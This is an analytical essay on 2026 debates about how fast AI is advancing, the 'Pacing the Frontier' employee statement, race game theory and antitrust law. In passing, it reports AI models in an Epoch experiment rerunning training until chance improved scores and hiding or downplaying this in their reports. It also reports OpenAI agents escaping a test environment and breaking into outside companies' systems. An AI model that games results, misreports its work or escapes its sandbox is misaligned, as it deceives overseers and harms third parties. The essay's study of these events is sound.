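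Anthropic has described a larger role for its AI, estimating in June 2026 that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in research, according to The Decoder. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's remark that people still set its research priorities, but the companies may differ on what counts as a priority rather than a smaller choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but says it could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

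Anthropic's hiring is another clue to what its leaders believe, and a harder one to fake. Co-founder Jack Clark told Reason magazine that the company was hiring more people with long experience than before, because "the returns on intuition are much greater". The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* explains that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments and can now use Claude instead.

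### Named researchers on the pace

Seventy-six people attached comments to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request for tools to slow AI down, and these include the clearest personal statements about the pace of AI. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years testing what AI models can do and still found that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the technology had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

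These statements compare the speed of AI progress with what two well-informed people expected. An unbiased forecaster would sometimes be surprised by a breakthrough and sometimes by a disappointment. Chan described only surprises at how fast AI had moved, so her earlier forecasts were probably too slow, and she could reasonably expect the same of her current ones. Her comment also suggests that working inside a lab had not been enough to foresee the progress.

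Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thought the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, was more concerned with whether progress was too fast. He expected new models every couple of weeks to significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and worried that work on those risks wouldn't keep up. Everyone quoted on the page had signed the request, so these comments help explain why signers were worried but can't show how many of their colleagues were.

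In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This puts the limit in the near future but leaves open whether the labs had already passed it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* presents his view alongside that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and thought that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate is about danger rather than speed, and someone who gave the same odds might want a slowdown, but might also think that it would fail or hand the lead to a less careful developer.

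### How earlier forecasts turned out

Lab leaders have long predicted faster progress than outside experts, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to compare the two sets of predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) about the future of AI. In the panel's first results (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were warning about. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and OpenAI produced a proof of one in September 2026.

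In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

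| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
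| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

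Todd's scoring is informative but informal. He chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030, so he was partly judging his own prediction. Revenue measures demand rather than capability. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

In a separate check, the research group Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The median respondent predicted that AI would score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and it scored 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for two tests of computer use and software engineering were fairly close, but the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore a bit strong for 2025, although the one large error was an underestimate.

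None of this directly tests ordinary lab staff. Company leaders' predictions are public and easy to score, but a chief executive who raises money on the promise of rapid progress is not a typical employee. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats employees of AI companies as a separate group, alongside economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. But its subject is AI's effect on the American economy, which depends on much besides how quickly the models improve.

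### Can AI do the research by itself?

Good benchmark results do not show whether AI will soon speed up its own development. AI would have to produce new research methods to do that, and its results on early tests of this are less impressive.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to come up with something as good as a training technique recently invented by humans. In that technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen it before. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results without help.

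Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. That fell to 15 per cent once the researchers accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded changes outside the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid or played this down in their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

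Epoch's result is consistent with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, because the intern works on well-defined tasks under a person's direction and Epoch's test removed that person. The result is evidence against the belief that AI could already run the whole research process in the autumn of 2026. But the test used only one invention, and Owen and Bye thought the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

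Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They tested AI agents on two research questions that human scientists had already answered but not yet published. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Kirgis and colleagues also explain why even very capable agents might not speed up progress much. Their argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does half of a lab's work a hundred times faster, the lab finishes only about twice as fast, because people still take as long to do the other half. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work by the same amount, the lab becomes about nine times faster. Much of the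 disagreement about future speed is about how large the remaining slow part is and whether AI will soon take it over. OpenAI, discussing its own data, likewise warned that the least automatable tasks would become the important bottlenecks.

Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 16 were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints, although only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

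In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

### Do insiders know more than outsiders?

Lab staff have their greatest advantage in judging how fast AI is improving now, because they use models months before the public does and can see internal results that companies never publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, so outside readers can't check how METR reached its conclusion. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs had seen one argument after another for an imminent slowdown turn out to be false. Lab staff's advantage may grow if labs keep in-house any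 models that can do AI research, as half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25.

Researchers with access to internal evidence are still uncertain. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. To predict future progress, insiders have to guess about methods that nobody has invented yet. Whether progress is too fast also depends partly on how quickly governments, schools and employers can adapt, and machine-learning engineers have no special knowledge of that.

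Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. This could explain much of the split between labs and academia, even if neither side has better evidence. After joining, employees hear the same ideas from colleagues and managers. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. Academics faced pressures too, and one PhD student thought that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers from Germany and Britain described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley, so location may matter as well as employer.

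Companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress, as the more sceptical interviewees pointed out, because their investors are paying for it to be rapid. But they can also have reasons to play it down, because evidence of fast automation invites regulation and may trigger a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a substantial speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review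 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

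## What did more than 1,100 lab employees ask for in July 2026?

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of three short paragraphs published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown of AI development. Some headlines suggested they had asked for more. The statement is about what happens if AI starts to speed up its own development. Governments may then want to slow it down at short notice, and they currently have no good way to do so. Far more lab employees signed this statement than had signed any earlier one on the risks of AI.

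### The argument and the request

The signers' argument has three steps. First, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which creates "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow too fast for people to understand or control. Second, society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Third, the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet. The signers' only request was that the US government "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

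In the first step, the signers wrote that the companies believe automation could be close, but did not say that the companies were right. The request would be reasonable even if the companies were wrong, since the worst result would be some unneeded tools.

The statement gives no examples of the tools meant in its third step. A large part of the technical problem is checking that a rival has really slowed down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points to a finding by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. MIRI found that an outsider with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. In principle, an inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a lab's work and check that the lab had reported it honestly. On governance, Mowshowitz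 discusses Tim Fist's response to the statement. Fist suggested starting with the government's own ability to monitor AI development and with better enforcement of export controls on chips.

### What the signers left out

A government could grant everything the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for by funding research and opening talks with other countries, without regulating any company. They did not call for a pause or a law, say how capable a model would have to be before pacing began, or propose a body to enforce the pacing. The 2023 pause letter had specified a length of time, a threshold and a fallback if the labs refused, none of which appear in *Pacing the Frontier*.

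The word "pace" also needs a definition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week later, defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition requires someone to choose the level and the jurisdiction. On these points, the signers said only that the effort should be international. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what the ability to pace means.

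The signers endorsed no particular measure, so other people could link the statement to their own proposals. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Congressman Ted Lieu connected it to a proposed "kill-switch" bill, though signing the statement did not commit anyone to supporting that bill.

People who wanted a stronger statement also criticized its vagueness. Nate Soares of MIRI, who went through it clause by clause, thought it far too mild and complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models escaping from test environments or future AI replacing humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures, and that the ambiguity was deliberate. That seems right, but the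 ambiguity also means that readers can infer less about a person's views from their signature.

The signers described their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", a phrase that seems to have been meant for the White House and that thezvi interprets as an attempt to connect the request to existing policy. The connection is rather loose, because a lab can use a model for its own research for months without releasing it. Monitoring releases would therefore miss much of the automated research that worried the signers. Brandon Houghton, a signer at OpenAI, warned in his comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier".

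Some news coverage described the request as a demand for immediate action. ABC30's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opens with top staff urging the government to slow AI down but later describes the request correctly. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". The comments show that this is true of only some signers.

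### Organisers, verification and trigger

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, but reports differ on their role in organising it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* says they organised it, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they helped to organise it, and Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) mentions only their support.

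Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The text was therefore not simply a list of demands from staff to management. OpenAI also endorsed it, so the company presumably did not strongly disagree with it.

It is less clear how the organisers checked signatures. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes all the signers as identity-verified, but its summary does not explain the check. An OpenAI employee listed under his online pseudonym, roon, said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had thought the pseudonym was "cooler". At least in his case, they evidently collected more information than they published. The list shows only an employer for anonymous signers, so readers have to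 trust the organisers that these people exist and work there.

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two outside companies. The disclosure probably made some people more willing to sign, but the statement does not mention the break-ins. Of the 70 comments attached by the evening of July 28, only one, from a data engineer at Meta, explicitly mentions them. Many more commenters were worried about the race between labs or about automated research.

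### Who signed

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on the day of publication lists 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 (24 per cent) anonymous. The table shows where they worked. Its fourth column is based on LinkedIn headcounts that Andrew Trask collected the same day and thezvi reproduces.

| Employer | Signers | Share of the list | Share of the workforce | Signers who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
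| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 9.6% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 3.2% | 15 |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) | 16 |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | No figure | 14 |
| xAI | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | No figure | 3 |

Trask's own percentages were slightly higher for Anthropic and OpenAI, because he counted signatures a little later by searching the web page for company names. His denominators are a bigger source of error. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which some people forget to update when they leave a company. Google's figure is the least reliable, because the list groups everyone from Google together, including a security executive at Google Cloud, while the headcount of 10,219 is for DeepMind. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed was therefore probably below 1.9 per cent, and the share of Google's entire workforce was far smaller.

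About 4 per cent of employees across the three companies with figures had signed. Nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, though it had little more than half as many staff as OpenAI, so describing the group as "employees of frontier AI companies" is somewhat misleading.

Nobody on the list gave xAI or its parent company, SpaceX, as their employer. The reason is unclear. The organisers may have had few contacts at xAI, or its staff may have disagreed with the statement or feared Musk's reaction. According to ABC30, Musk had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for an international standards body, so xAI's employees were not following an obvious company position against coordination. The small "others" group includes people from the start-ups Thinking Machines and Inherent, and one anonymous employee of Mistral, a French developer.

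The letter gained 159 names in about the first day and a half, bringing the total to 1,293 on the morning of July 30, according to Notebookcheck. It gained only 31 more over the next three days, reaching 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Most of the people who were willing to sign, and whom the organisers could reach, had apparently done so by the end of July. Later signers included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

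Senior scientists were much better represented than ordinary staff. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer and OpenAI's chief research officer. Among chief executives, Amodei signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg were not on the July 28 list.

People outside safety research signed too. One was Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous body of data. He commented that Claude's growing share of the work had "significantly increased our rate of progress", and that being able to slow down deliberately seemed prudent. Other signers included several members of OpenAI's pretraining team, some recruiters and salespeople, and Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The proportion of signers who do capability research is unknown, because hundreds gave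 no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which could cover many kinds of work.

### Where the signers disagree

The Decoder notes that the signers' comments differ on whether to slow down, when to do it and who should be in charge.

Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was much more guarded. He wrote of a "possible need" for coordination and wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government got involved. He found the statement useful because it helped establish common knowledge.

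In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose that most researchers at two rival labs would accept a slowdown if the other lab joined in, but each group thinks the other would refuse, so neither proposes one. A public list of names can correct that mistake by making their willingness common knowledge, even if the government ignores the request. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped people at labs in China and the United States would see that the others also wanted to slow down, which he thought would make coordination possible.

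Others besides Gao wanted to slow down soon. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, went furthest, writing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

Not all 1,134 signers thought that AI was already moving too fast, and some thought that slowing it down might backfire. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet. Meta's Dawn Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need, but argued that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather governments planned it carefully than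 improvised.

Few of the comments are about what the rules should be. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called most plainly for outside regulation, asking for "binding regulatory oversight of frontier AI development and deployment now" because she considered the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin with more transparency at home about how labs train frontier models and use them internally, so that the public could decide democratically on the pace. By slowing down, Grace Atwood of Anthropic meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research.

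Several signers were wary of the power that pacing would give to whoever controlled it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped that any tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people, and he signed hoping that an early start would produce something better.

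The signers were more united in wanting an international effort, but they disagreed on who should take part. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. According to thezvi, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote separately that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country or organization". None of the 70 comments mentions the European Union or Britain.

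### What a signature shows

At least 330 people at OpenAI supported the request, and the true number could be much larger. The other 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff may have disagreed, never seen the statement, thought it too weak or not wanted to sign anything, and we can't tell which from the list. The signers also aren't a representative sample of lab opinion, because people who sign a statement about the dangers of AI tend to be more worried than people who don't.

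The comments come from an even more selective group. Only 6 per cent of signers had written one by July 28, and the share was 23 per cent among Meta's signers but 4 per cent among Anthropic's. The comments can show the range of views among signers, but counting them would give Meta's small group far too much weight.

Amodei's signature makes Anthropic's total particularly hard to interpret. His employees could see that signing was safe, which would have encouraged people who already agreed but might otherwise have kept quiet. Others may have had no strong opinion but signed because they trusted his judgement or wanted to appear on a public list beside their boss. Anthropic has also tended to hire people who worry about AI, so its staff might have signed in large numbers whatever Amodei did. Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each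 of these causes contributed to the difference.

Employees at Meta had less encouragement to sign, since Zuckerberg attacked rival labs' talk of "doom" on the day the statement came out. Each of Meta's 62 signatures is therefore probably stronger evidence of personal conviction than one of Anthropic's 533. People who signed anonymously got no credit from bosses or colleagues, so if the organisers' checks were sound, they most likely signed because they agreed with the request.

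The total is also a poor measure of how much opinion changed after 2024. At OpenAI, 22 times as many current employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* as had publicly supported SB 1047, but because the company had grown, the share of staff rose only from about 2 per cent at most to about 3 per cent. The SB 1047 signers had also contradicted their employer, whereas the 2026 signers asked for research and diplomacy in words that OpenAI had helped to choose. The earlier statement is therefore better evidence that some employees wanted rules their company did not.

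## Why do they ask for rules instead of slowing down themselves?

Lab employees who ask governments to slow AI progress usually argue that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer. The July 2026 signers blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race as a collective-action problem. It quotes a 2019 definition by Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it does better by not cooperating.

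The argument is also convenient for the labs, because it lets them keep building what they warn about. How far it excuses them depends on fairly simple arithmetic and on what happens when a lab slows down alone.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting money, standing and safety together. A's number comes first.

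| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each still gains a point by breaking the promise.

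Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 points on any lab that races. Racing against a slow rival now earns 2 instead of 4, and racing against a fast one earns 0 instead of 2. Slowing still earns 3 and 1, so it is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 point. Both labs slow down, and each gets 3 without paying the fine. Because both do better than they did without the law, a company can sincerely ask the government to ban something the company itself is doing.

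The fine has to cover both labs. If only A faces it, A slows down, but B still races because it prefers 4 to 3. A then gets 1, less than the 2 it would get with no law. A company in A's position could reasonably oppose such a law and still welcome one that covered everybody. Amodei made the same point in the essay that VandeHei and Allen quote: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

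### What the example leaves out

Labs don't make this choice only once, since they face it again with every new model. Suppose each lab slows down for as long as the other does, and races for good once the other has cheated. A cheat then earns 4 in one round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If a lab values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, slowing down pays when

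3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Two labs that care at least half as much about the next round as about this one could keep to a deal without any regulator.

For that to work, each lab has to notice when the other cheats, which is hard because training runs are private. Future rounds also have to matter to each lab. A lab that expects automated AI research to put the leader permanently out of reach has little reason to protect later cooperation, so its *d* falls towards zero. The people most worried about recursive self-improvement therefore have the most reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will last.

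Reputation can change the numbers too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a good reputation were worth more than one point, slowing down would be the best choice even for a lab acting alone.

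This probably works better for practices that don't put a lab at much of a disadvantage. A lab can publish its risk analyses and still have the best model, but a lab that slows down a lot may lose the researchers who want to work on the best model. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that his strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but leading also accelerates the field.

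The example also ignores any disaster that would hurt both labs. Suppose that if either lab races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 20 points. That is an expected loss of 2 points each, whoever is racing:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does best by copying B. If B slows, A earns 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, and if B races, A earns −1 by slowing and 0 by racing. Both labs would slow down if they trusted each other to do it, so they need reliable inspections more than fines. Some of the July signers hoped that their public list of names would help build that trust.

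A deal is harder to make and enforce with more than two labs. Five American companies and several Chinese ones are in or near the race, and in the second table, the full risk returns if even one lab refuses to slow down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own in at least one respect. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

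The delay seems to have given the world much less extra time than that. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods in the meantime.

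The group expects more from waiting periods, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version.

| Waiting period | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

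These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for 14 days assume the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Those for 60 to 90 days generously assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period applies again to each new model, so its effects add up, while the pretraining delay happens once.

The AI Futures Project wants a full pause on AI research as soon as possible, so a finding that smaller steps achieve little helps its case. Even if its estimate is several times too low, the delay gained a couple of weeks at most. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated aim was a safer next model, and better security for the weights is useful even if the dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon.

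The delay also casts doubt on the claim that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic did so less than two weeks after news of the stock market debut became public, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios. Labs can evidently risk short pauses, but neither case shows what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

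A joint slowdown would achieve more, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law lets a company slow its own work, but it restricts agreements between competitors. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, so courts won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that if labs agreed to hold back their models, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction of output, which can be illegal *per se*.

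The first table shows why competition officials worry. Both labs gain if they slow down together, just as two oil companies gain if they agree to pump less. An official can't easily tell whether the labs are better off because they have avoided accidents or because they compete less.

A safety argument may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this as a reason to ban it. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the case arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

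Uncertainty about antitrust law already affects what labs discuss. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. He testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members "have not had a conversation" about how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. In late 2024 the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and official advice on a particular plan often takes months.

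Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. An article in *Just Security* counters that guidance from federal agencies would not protect labs from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Its writers support an exemption bill and gave input to the bill's sponsors, so the article is not neutral.

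U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026, five days before the lab employees published their statement. The bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce certain risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. The list also includes AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers substantially more likely, so the bill could cover the July signers' main fear.

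The conditions are fairly strict:

- The companies must tell the Justice Department in writing, before they start, which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks overall.

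The bill has weaknesses. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to the clause on sharing information but not to the clause on delays, which relies on the exclusive-purpose test to prevent those practices. The government must also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn that the labs had agreed to slow down, or why.

More fundamentally, the bill would allow a slowdown but not require one. In the situation shown in the first table, either lab could still break a deal, so the labs would need to write penalties into their agreement or trust each other.

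The Trump administration reacted coldly when the labs asked for an antitrust exemption. In September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion, but a later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that his colleagues shared it. Critics of big technology companies also responded badly, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Congress had been more receptive. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

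### "They could just stop"

When the July statement came out, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web noted that the criticism stings because some of the signers set the pace themselves.

The objection that they should slow down themselves has little force against an engineer, who can stop working on AI but can't stop the company. Anthropic kept developing AI after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left in September. He left because he did not want to contribute to a race in which, he said, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

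Chief executives have the power to stop training at their own labs. Their best argument for continuing is that if one lab stopped, its rivals would carry on and the world would lose that lab's safety research and influence. This argument is more convincing for a lab in the middle of the field than for the leaders. If the leading lab stopped, its rivals would have nobody to chase and no newer model to distil, so the whole field might slow down somewhat. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is for postponing one training run, so it doesn't apply to a lab that stops training altogether.

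Amodei also has reasons to keep going besides competition. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's potential benefits to medicine and science, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Someone who thinks the technology is worth building will sometimes develop it quickly even when nobody else does, and the race model is no excuse for that part of the decision.

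A lab could also take a middle course between racing and stopping by announcing exactly how much it would slow down if certain rivals did the same. If they refused, it would lose nothing. OpenAI's charter makes a somewhat similar promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. A more precise offer would be a better test of sincerity, although a cautious lawyer might see it as an invitation to collude.

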